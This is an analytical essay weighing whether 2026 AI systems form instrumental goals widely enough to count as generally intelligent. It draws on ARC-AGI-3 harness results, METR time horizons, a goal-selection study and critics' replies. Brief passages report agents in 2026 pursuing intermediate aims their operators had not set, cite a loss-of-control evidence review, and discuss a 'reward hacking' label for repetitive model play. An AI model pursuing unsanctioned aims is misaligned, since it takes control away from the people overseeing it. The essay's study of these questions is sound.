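It can be hard to tell which reasons are the wrong ones. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to count positions, which it does badly unless it can run code. Mitchell objected that people solve these puzzles without counting. Millière and Rathkopf mostly side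 with Webb. They say that people also have to track how many steps to take along the new alphabet, but find this easy because they can look back at it.

On this account, a demand is irrelevant if it lowers the score and is separate from the ability being tested. The second condition prevents researchers from excusing every failure. Poor counting may excuse a poor result in a test of analogy, but not in a test of arithmetic. In a test of instrumental goals, an agent's failure would be excusable if it had no permission to install the library it needed, but not if it never thought of looking for a substitute, because that is the ability being tested.

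How much this matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital that needs a working schedule may not care why a system failed, but anyone who wants to know whether the system is generally intelligent has to, because step 1 is about what a system can do.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing an ability because a machine exercises it differently. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no human uses that method, whereas a table of memorised sums can't handle new ones. Some might object that human thought is the only yardstick we have. Millière and Rathkopf reply that it is a good place to start. Human abilities suggest what to look for in a machine, but not every intelligent system has to have them.

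Researchers can then use experiments to test whether a machine has a particular ability. In the dispute over the shuffled alphabet, they could let the models run code, stop people from looking back at the letters, and see whose scores changed.

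## What AI systems do when they must find their own intermediate goals

To test whether an AI system can find its own intermediate goals, researchers need tasks that are new to the system and that nobody has already broken into steps. Watching a coding agent install a missing library isn't such a test. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark comes closer than most tests, and AI scores on it rose from almost zero to almost perfect during 2026.

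### Games without instructions

The benchmark consists of 135 small games, which ARC Prize's designers made by hand. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. The games have no instructions, and the designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". An AI system receives only a short message, which in its original version began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

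The public game cd82 shows a container and, in the top left corner, a target picture. One key rotates the container and another applies paint. The player has to discover what both keys do, guess that the aim is to reproduce the target, and rotate the container correctly before applying paint. Rotating the container is an instrumental goal because it only serves to make the next step work.

Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. To rule out lucky wins, ARC Prize had a program press keys at random for up to a million moves. A game failed this check if the program beat any level after the first. The designers also compared the games to make sure that a program written for one would be little help with another.

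*ARC-AGI-3* lists "goal-setting" among the abilities that the benchmark tests. The message supplies the final goal, which is to win, and the player has to work out what winning consists of and how to get there, much as the servant had to decide what would make the wedding guests comfortable. The games thus test the ability that step 1 of the argument requires, which is working out means that nobody supplied. They don't test whether an AI system can choose a new final goal, as the retired accountant did when she took up the cello. They also don't test self-initiation, because the software prompts the AI system for a move on every turn.

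### How the scoring works

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The human baseline for a level is the number of moves that the median player needed, counting only players who completed the level. An AI system's score for the level is

level score = (human baseline ÷ the system's moves)²

with a ceiling slightly above 100 per cent. If the baseline is 10 moves and the system takes 20, it scores 25 per cent, and if it takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. ARC Prize squares the ratio so that a system can't earn much by trying everything.

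Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. Suppose a system completes only the first three levels, each in twice the human number of moves. Its score is (1/15 + 2/15 + 3/15) × 25 per cent, which is 10 per cent. If it had matched the human baseline on those three levels, it would have scored 40 per cent. A system can therefore complete most of a game's levels and still get a low score.

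In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. Testers who gave up got nothing for the levels they didn't reach, and slow players lost points on the levels they finished.

The score counts only moves made in the game, so, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system can compute for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. People can also stop and think, but they can't try out thousands of positions in their heads, so a system that uses fewer moves than a person has not necessarily done less work.

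### Why one model has two scores

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI system scored half of one per cent. These are some of the results since then on the semi-private games, a set of 55 that the public can't see:

| System | Date | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, as rescored in April | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
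| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider's | 99.9% |

The scores in this series aren't strictly comparable. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reworded its prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5 per cent. The new prompt explicitly invited models to pass notes to themselves from one turn to the next. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because this would have cost about $40,000. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says that the foundation had time to test that model at only one level of reasoning effort. But a change of wording seems unlikely to account for a rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent.

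A harness is the software that connects a language model to a task. In these games, it sends the model the current picture, passes the model's chosen move to the game, and determines how much of the model's earlier work to include in each request. A language model retains nothing between requests, so it can use its earlier work only if the harness sends that work again.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives a model the notes from its earlier replies but discards its private reasoning, the often much longer working-out that comes before each reply. When the history grows too long, the harness also drops the oldest part. OpenAI complained that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again from scratch on every move. The company built its own harness, which kept the private reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it. With this harness, the model's score on the public games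 rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

OpenAI ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in a higher score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. In September, though, it tested Astra both with and without such settings. The provider's harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps private reasoning and summarises long histories, much as OpenAI had recommended. The run with this harness scored 99.9 per cent and cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 run that scored 62.7 per cent without it.

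With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the provider's harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, notes that this is 34 points more than Astra scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had made too, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Those scores come from different harnesses, and the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and Sol's 7.8.

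In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning set to "none" but only 17.5 per cent with it set to "low", which suggests that lost reasoning was the main problem. Perhaps a model that can't reason in private does more of its thinking in its notes, which the standard harness keeps.

### Which score to compare with people

The higher score is the better test of step 4, the claim that today's best AI forms instrumental goals less widely than humans do, because human players remembered why they had made their last move. If ARC Prize had made them forget their reasoning after every move and rely on notes, they would surely have done worse, and nobody would have concluded that they couldn't form subgoals.

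A harness would spoil the comparison if it supplied ideas as well as memory. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that results like the 97.1 per cent partly measure the intelligence of the people who designed the harness. The provider's harness for Astra contains no strategy for the games, so the subgoals must have come from the model.

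ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness. This view has some merit, because deciding what to write down for later is a useful instrumental goal. Astra evidently did this well enough to win many games, though it lost others by doing it badly. But this is only one instrumental goal, and a player with an ordinary memory seldom needs it.

In the provider's harness, Astra averaged 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level than the human baseline. So in these games, step 4 is false of the best AI of October 2026. People remain much cheaper. ARC Prize paid them about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost about $340 per game.

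Astra may also have had more relevant practice than the human players. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could generate vast numbers of similar games and train a model on them, so that the model has less need to adapt to anything new. ARC Prize suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. ARC Prize reports no such sign for Astra, and it deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. If Astra did have such practice, its score would be weaker evidence that it can form goals in an unfamiliar setting, though people who grew up with video games also have some practice.

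The phrase "many kinds of setting" leaves more room for step 4. All 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 take place on the same grid, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, so a perfect score can't show that a machine would know what to do when the bus doesn't come. The laboratory experiments on human planning had the same limitation.

### Having the wrong goal, or none

A system can fail a game because it never thinks of the right subgoal, or because it thinks of it but doesn't carry it out. Both failures produce the same score, but replays can help distinguish them. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 replays by two models that had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. It wrote down a winning strategy for each public game, used AI tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and had a person check the findings.

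By the fourth move of the painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified in its reasoning the key that turned the container, and by the sixth, the key that applied paint. But it never combined these facts into a plan to turn the container first and then paint, so it failed to form a subgoal even though it had all the information it needed.

Opus 4.7 failed differently in a game labelled ka59. It completed the first level in 37 moves, but on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. It had formed an instrumental goal but didn't drop it after many clicks achieved nothing.

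GPT-5.5 had the opposite weakness. In a game about reflections, it correctly identified the mirror effect in its reasoning, but then moved on to comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concludes that this model was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to turn it into a plan. Forming a goal requires adopting it as well as thinking of it, so GPT-5.5 had done only part of what was needed.

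OpenAI's complaint about the harness suggests a different explanation. A player that loses its reasoning after every move would probably keep reconsidering what kind of game it is playing. GPT-5.5 may have started to form a plan and then lost it. ARC Prize also had to study this model in a special test mode, because it didn't return its reasoning in the normal mode.

Some failures may have occurred before any planning started. People saw coloured pictures, while the models received each picture as text, with a symbol for every square. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* claims in its full title that "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". If that is right, the low scores of early 2026 reveal little about whether models could form subgoals, because a model that can't make out the objects in a game can't plan what to do with them. *ARC-AGI-3* had argued that perception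 couldn't be what was holding models back, since Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game with the Duke harness. That score shows the model could perceive that game well enough, but it doesn't explain why the model scored zero on the other game with or without the harness.

By July, AI systems had less trouble finding their own intermediate goals. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflection by itself, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. Astra's notes went further, with one that reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms on the screen. This is a clear record of instrumental goals, because each item is an intermediate state to bring about, in a set order, for the sake of a later one.

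In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle fights, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human players had no such tools, so this result shouldn't be compared with theirs. But nobody had suggested that Astra build these tools, and building a tool in order to win is an instrumental goal two steps removed from winning.

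Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need far more moves than people, even in games they eventually won. This was true only of systems that try everything. The strongest models tended either to miss how a game worked or, once they had grasped it, to play about as efficiently as people. So when they did worse than people in these games, the reason was rarely that they carried out a plan badly. But the games leave little time to lose track of a plan, since most people finished or gave up within about ten minutes.

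### Choosing what to aim for

Psychologists usually give people a goal and watch how they pursue it. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let participants choose their own goals. They compared 175 people from an earlier experiment with five language models, and ran each model 50 times.

The task was a game about alchemy. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions to brew, then picked two or four ingredients in order. A correct sequence filled the flask, and a wrong one left it empty. Each potion had one fixed recipe. A simple potion had 12 possible recipes, because any of four ingredients could come first and any of the remaining three second. After some practice, players had 144 turns to brew whatever they liked. They then took a test in which they had to make every potion. Nobody had told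 the human players about the test, and they earned nothing extra for learning the recipes.

| Player | Chose the same potion as on the previous turn | Correct on free turns | Correct in the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

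People typically learned one recipe after another, then cycled through the potions they knew, as if rehearsing. GPT-5 usually found one recipe and brewed it repeatedly. Its median test score was 17 per cent, about what a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six.

Molinaro and colleagues measured the variety of each player's choices by entropy:

H = −(the sum, over the six potions, of p × ln p)

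Here p is the share of turns on which the player chose that potion. H is 0 for a player who always chooses the same potion and about 1.79 for one who chooses all six equally often. People averaged 1.67, Gemini 1.51 and GPT-5 only 0.12.

Freely choosing a potion is a small case of setting a goal, though from only six options. Step 4 concerns finding means, so the models' repetition is a poor argument for it. It also isn't clear that GPT-5 made a mistake, since the instructions described how to brew potions but didn't require anyone to learn all the recipes. Molinaro and colleagues call the repetition "reward hacking", meaning that the model kept using a known solution to get a good result. One could equally say that GPT-5 did what the game appeared to require, while people were curious about the other potions.

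Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to find the means to its goal. It kept choosing the same potion but was right on only 7 per cent of turns, no better than guessing. The prompt listed everything it had already tried, so it would have found a simple potion's recipe within 12 attempts if it had ruled out the combinations that had failed. Many people searched similarly, trying the first ingredient with the second, then the first with the third, and so on, so they didn't have to remember every failure. None of the models did this nearly as often.

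But when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and kept the game's structure, Claude's success rose from 7 to 45 per cent, so it could evidently search better than it had in the alchemy game. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment. When Molinaro and colleagues asked it to think step by step, its brewing improved to 99 per cent correct on the free turns, but it repeated the same potion even more often and reached only 32 per cent in the test. Telling models to behave like students in a psychology experiment made little difference.

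A second game tested whether players would abandon an instrumental goal that was no longer useful. Players earned a point for each fishing net they filled, and a net could hold only one kind of animal. Each round offered different amounts of crab, octopus and fish. Switching to another kind emptied the net but was sometimes the quicker way to fill it. Filling a net with crab was therefore only a means of earning points, and a sensible player would switch when octopus became much more plentiful.

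People held on too long, averaging 3.17 on a scale where 0 is ideal and higher numbers mean more stubbornness, compared with 4.55 for GPT-5 and 2.49 for Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed animals in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, gave up too soon. Gemini filled about as many nets as people did, but the human results were public, so its training data may have included them.

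These results are already old. Molinaro and colleagues tested one newer model, GPT-5.4, which played the alchemy game through the same kind of web page that people had used. It tended to repeat the same potion and the same ingredients even when they were wrong, and succeeded on 27 per cent of turns. Much stronger systems have appeared since. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on a weekly ranking of AI models, lists Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra for late November 2026. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other models in the study makes it risky to guess how these newer systems would behave without running the experiment again.

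### Tasks that take hours or days

A game that lasts ten minutes needs only a few subgoals. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how they cope with longer work. It records how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results that shows how an agent's chance of success falls as the human working time rises. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human working time at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. This describes the difficulty of the work, and the agent itself may need much less time.

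In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The latest value the tests can measure with any confidence is about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower limit of 16 hours.

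METR warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its present tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and estimating it requires enough tasks that are hard for the agent. If the agent succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks, its time horizon lies beyond most of the data, and one or two extra failures can move the estimate by hours. An estimate of 30 hours, for example, would mainly reflect the shape of the fitted curve.

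Nobody could do 12 hours of skilled programming without setting intermediate goals, so these results are strong evidence that AI agents can work out the means to an end, at least in software. The results are less useful for explaining why agents fail, because METR's figure doesn't distinguish between an agent that didn't think of a necessary step and one that thought of it but wrote faulty code. The agents were also given their tasks, so the results don't show whether they can start work unprompted or set their own final goals.

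In several incidents during 2026, AI agents pursued intermediate aims that nobody had set for them. These agents were also working out means to an end, although the people in charge would have preferred different ones. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) had reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for agency, which they define to include autonomy and the complexity of a system's goals, as only "weakly plausible" because it came from a few narrow experiments. They warned that this rating reflects limited evidence, not a low probability.

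Research is a harder test than programming because the researcher often can't tell in advance which steps will be needed. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still decide what OpenAI should study. By this description, it works out how to reach goals but doesn't set them or start its own projects.

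OpenAI made these measurements itself. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that a person had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. That figure leaves out tasks that failed even with help.

How much this supports step 4 depends on what the people did when they stepped in. If they restarted a crashed program, the agent had the right plan and needed help carrying it out. If they pointed out that the experiment needed a comparison group, the agent had missed an instrumental goal that a good human researcher would have set at the start.

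## Whether matching today's best AI would be enough

Suppose a company proves that its new system does everything GPT-6 Astra can do, exactly as well. According to step 5 of the argument, this match would not make the system generally intelligent.

The step can be read in two ways, both of them reconstructions. It may mean that matching the best AI doesn't qualify a system as generally intelligent, because some AI is always the best. Or it may mean that the best AI of October 2026 lacks something general intelligence needs, so any system with exactly the same abilities lacks it too.

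### The best AI as a yardstick

If a system counted as generally intelligent whenever it matched the best AI of its day, the best AI would always qualify, because it matches itself. Deep Blue was arguably the best AI of 1997, so by this standard it would have been generally intelligent, although it could only play chess. It would also have stopped being generally intelligent as soon as somebody built a better machine, even though Deep Blue itself had not changed.

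The first reading is therefore true, but it would be true whatever AI could do, so it is no evidence against Astra. Anyone who equals the best swimmer in an Olympic team can certainly swim, but equalling the best swimmer in a family is no achievement if nobody in the family can swim. To know which case today's best AI resembles, we have to look at what it can do, because its rank would be the same in both.

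This reading also causes trouble for step 3, which makes humans the standard because nothing else known forms instrumental goals as widely. That rule, too, chooses the standard by who holds the record. If a machine one day formed such goals more widely than people do, the machine would become the standard, and people would stop being generally intelligent without having lost any ability. A defender of the human standard needs a better reason, and has one that nobody had for choosing Deep Blue. People agreed that humans were generally intelligent before anyone ranked them against machines, and Daily Nous quotes Chen, Belkin and their co-authors calling humans "paradigm examples" of general intelligence.

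### A seal, an alien and a programmer

The second reading makes a claim about what AI can do, so it could be false. One way to test it is to imagine something else with the same abilities. This is useful because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, AI is likely to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, and we may judge such a mixture differently in a machine than in a living creature.

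The best AI systems of March 2026 could do about half a day's skilled programming but made almost no progress in ARC Prize's games, which come without instructions. A seal that could write software and discuss law but made no progress in those games would be the cleverest animal anyone had ever met. Few people would hold the games against it, because they would be comparing it with other seals.

A psychologist might be more careful. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, recall pigeons that Herrnstein and Loveland trained in 1964 to pick out photographs with people in them. The birds later sorted photographs they had never seen, but that doesn't imply they could reason flexibly about anything else. The seal's failure at the games would likewise be a reason to ask whether its skill at programming was narrow.

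If an alien sent us correct proofs by radio and then failed at the games, we would probably look for excuses, such as that it has no eyes or that coloured squares mean nothing to it. Chen and colleagues start by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daniel Story points out in the discussion on Daily Nous that an alien without a body might be very intelligent and still not meet this definition, because it couldn't do the tasks that involve controlling a body. Kenny Easwaran says in the same discussion that the intelligence of some animals and artificial systems may be too different from ours for either to count as "more general". If he is right, the alien's failure at the games might show only that its range of abilities is different from ours.

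Finally, imagine a woman with the same profile. She programs brilliantly and speaks dozens of languages, but she forgets each conversation when it ends and can't work out a game that most people finish or give up within ten minutes. Her friends would send her to a neurologist. David Duffy, another commenter, compares language models to neurological patients, including people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, but he doesn't think such deficits stop anyone from being generally intelligent.

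Most of us would agree with him about the woman, but our agreement may rest on the assumption that she can also make tea, calm a crying child and find her way to city hall. The thought experiment gives her only the AI's abilities, which is hard to keep in mind while picturing a person.

The satirical post *The quest for general intelligence is hitting a wall* assesses people as if they were disappointing software. Its complaints are that even the best-trained people struggle to multiply 16-bit numbers and that people pursue their own goals despite explicit instructions. These complaints are fair, but nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence, so a list of failures proves little unless it is clear which failures matter.

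Step 1 requires the creature to be able to find means that nobody supplied, in many kinds of setting. If we ask only about that ability, it no longer matters whether we picture a seal or a programmer, but the answer still depends heavily on which month's AI we have in mind.

Johnson writes that in March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that people in a Turing test judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, far more often than they did actual humans. A creature like that would converse well. But o3-preview, a model built for reasoning, solved hardly any of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while the average person tested solved more than half. Finding the rule behind such a puzzle is not the same as finding a subgoal, but a creature that so rarely grasps what a new situation requires won't often find the means to deal with it, which made the second reading plausible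 at the time.

The evidence for March 2026 is mixed. The models could do half a day of programming, which takes many intermediate goals, but they failed almost completely at the games. They could manage in one familiar setting but not in unfamiliar ones, which is roughly what the second reading claims. They probably failed at the games partly because the standard harness discarded their reasoning.

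By September 2026, Astra was winning nearly all the games in fewer moves than the median player, at least when it could keep its reasoning. The September creature therefore had whatever the March one had lacked for these games. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists other jobs that OpenAI says Astra can do, such as laying out a circuit board, building an animated car transmission and drafting a tax return. OpenAI chose these examples, and all of them are done on a computer. Even so, someone who holds the second reading for September can no longer rely on the old evidence. They have to name a different gap, such as an inability to cope with problems away from a screen, and produce evidence that Astra has it.

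### The case that general intelligence is already here

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks rejected the second reading in February 2026, when the best systems were much weaker than Astra. Their comment in *Nature* is the most complete argument against that reading.

They use people as the standard for how much breadth and depth of ability general intelligence requires. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

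Next they reject requirements that no person meets. Nobody knows everything or can do every cognitive task. Johnson reports them saying that an octopus can control its eight arms independently, and that we don't think less of human intelligence for lacking this ability. Models sometimes state false information confidently, but people have false memories. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so a model that does the same isn't less intelligent for it. They also say slow learning doesn't count against a machine, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

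Chen and colleagues think the best models have passed the first two of their three tiers of evidence, which correspond roughly to a schoolchild and an expert. The expert tier includes competent practical and creative reasoning as well as olympiad medals. They don't require the third tier, revolutionary discoveries, because few humans reach it. We credit strangers with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, usually a short conversation, without examining their brains.

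The last step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain what we observe. The main rival hypothesis is that language models only recombine patterns from their training text, which implies that they must fail on truly new problems. When a model solves one, a sceptic can answer that the problem wasn't truly new, and can say the same when a model later solves a harder one. A sceptic who does this after every success is no longer predicting anything. So Chen, the lead author, concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

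Much of this is persuasive. It is fair to compare a machine with one person rather than all of humanity, and sceptics should say what would count as a new problem before a machine solves one.

The octopus example supports excusing a creature only from abilities that belong to a different kind of body, and Chen and colleagues need more than that. In March 2026, a month after their comment, the best models still failed at games that ordinary members of the public could finish. Working out an unfamiliar game doesn't depend on having a human body, and it is close to the "flexible, general competence" that Chen says is the real question. Their case therefore had a gap at the point where step 1 applies, and Astra's results in September did more to fill it than anything in the comment.

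*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the comment, suggests that the question probably has no single answer, because human-level intelligence consists of interrelated abilities and AI has only some of them. That is a good reason to ask about one ability at a time, as in step 1.

### Replies about how the machines do it

Several critics answer that good behaviour isn't enough, because it matters what produces it. Tim Maudlin's huge look-up table, which stores a reply to every possible input, is the simplest example. In the same discussion on Daily Nous, he defends the use of background knowledge by arguing that a glance is enough to identify an apple in a grocer's shop, unless you know that people have been making convincing copies and that you may be looking at one.

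The effect can be large. If 999 in 1,000 apple-shaped things in a shop are apples, you can be almost certain at a glance that you're looking at one. In a theatre's prop room where nine out of ten are wax, the chance is only one in ten. So wanting more evidence from a machine than from a person isn't mere prejudice.

In the prop room, though, you could settle the question by taking a bite. When another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough to show that a machine was intelligent, Maudlin said no and cited the lookup table again. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good outputs without being larger than the visible universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. We know the table is unintelligent because we know it only looks up stored answers. Nobody knows that Astra works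 this way, and its success at private games is evidence that it doesn't.

Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that we know how language models work. They are trained statistically to predict the next piece of text, and this mechanism is enough to explain what they do without appealing to intelligence. We have no such alternative explanation for people. He thinks that establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

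This condition is strange, because people would fail it if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of cells and chemistry. Vannacci would presumably answer that people don't have to meet it, because we formed the concept of intelligence by looking at them. But then the condition applies only to machines, and any machine we understood well enough would fail it, however capable it was. The mechanism he describes also explains less than he suggests. Training to predict text explains how a model came about, much as natural selection explains how people did, but neither explains how anyone thought of borrowing a pump. Bergen, who wrote the comment with three others, told Johnson that researchers don't understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems.

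Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, first argues that the definition of intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks is circular if "cognitive tasks" means tasks that require intelligence. Feser also argues that the definition is too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal, which wouldn't distinguish it from pyrite. Feser instead defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason from one proposition to another.

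Feser then compares AI to stage magic. However good the show, we know it isn't real magic, because the performers use sleight of hand and illusion. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, never to their meaning. The letters "love" usually express the concept of love, so a program that keeps track of the letters can produce sentences like those of someone who understands them. More data may remove any particular mistake, but he thinks that only makes the imitation more convincing.

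He is right that a definition based on performance can't detect an imitation that performs perfectly. The comparison with magic works less well for finding means to ends. The woman a magician appears to saw in half gets up in one piece, so the sawing never happened, whereas a program that works out a route round a closed bridge really does get its passenger to the airport.

Feser could reply that the program had no goal, because having a goal requires understanding what the goal means. In that case no computer could ever meet step 1, and step 5 would always be true whatever AI systems did, so the comparison between people and machines in step 4 would be unnecessary. Readers of his post reasonably asked whether there is anything in particular that computers will never be able to do if he is right, but the post doesn't answer that question.

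The letter *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, which *Nature* published in reply to the comment, relies more on evidence. In their longer version, Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that a generally intelligent system would do well on benchmarks, but deny that doing well on them shows general intelligence. Companies now train models on material that closely resembles the tests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe medical models that still answered accurately when key information was missing, yet became unreliable when the cases changed slightly, which suggests they weren't using the information a doctor would.

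Their best example is an experiment that asked people and language models to judge the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models tended to give a confident verdict even if the prompt said the evidence was uncertain. This difference would matter on an errand, because someone who knows she isn't sure when city hall closes will call to check, while a system that is always confident has no reason to form the goal of checking.

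According to the letter, current models also lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and depend on people to set and check their tasks. The complaint about reasoning was weaker by September. The one about depending on people still had some force, since people had to step in during most of the long research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

### Who denied it in 2026

In January, Demis Hassabis said that existing systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He said they still needed to learn from a few examples, learn continuously, and improve their long-term memory, reasoning and planning. He put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50 per cent.

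He defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest artists and scientists. No individual has all of those abilities, so a machine's failure to meet this definition proves little. His list of gaps is more useful, because ordinary people learn continuously and remember what happened last year, and researchers can check whether a machine does the same.

At the same meeting, Yann LeCun said that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence. He thinks people can plan because they can predict the consequences of their actions, and that language models can't do this in the physical world. He pointed out that a system that passes the bar exam still can't run a household robot. If he is right, language models lack the ability that forming instrumental goals requires. Astra did predict the consequences of its moves in ARC Prize's games, but those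 games take place on a grid of squares, so they don't test his claim about the physical world.

Two months later, Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) noted that nobody could agree on what Huang's claim meant. OpenAI then released Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Huang, whose company supplied the chips used to train Astra, announced that AGI had arrived.

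The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes Marcus as saying that Astra "still falls short" by conventional definitions. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026), he thought it might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. But Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra impressive and is pleased that it builds explicit models of the games it plays, something he had recommended for years. He says nobody knows how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

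ARC Prize, whose test had prompted much of the excitement, also declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and thinks its games cover too little of ordinary life to show that a system has this ability.

Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reports two more denials that Astra is AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe it is, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a reason to suspend judgement, since it counts equally against saying that Astra falls short. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, whose prediction is the easiest of these to check, said he would be amazed if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

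### Moving the standard and correcting the test

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accuses sceptics of changing the rules. It says that Marcus helped to develop one definition of AGI but then shifted the debate to his ten criteria, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

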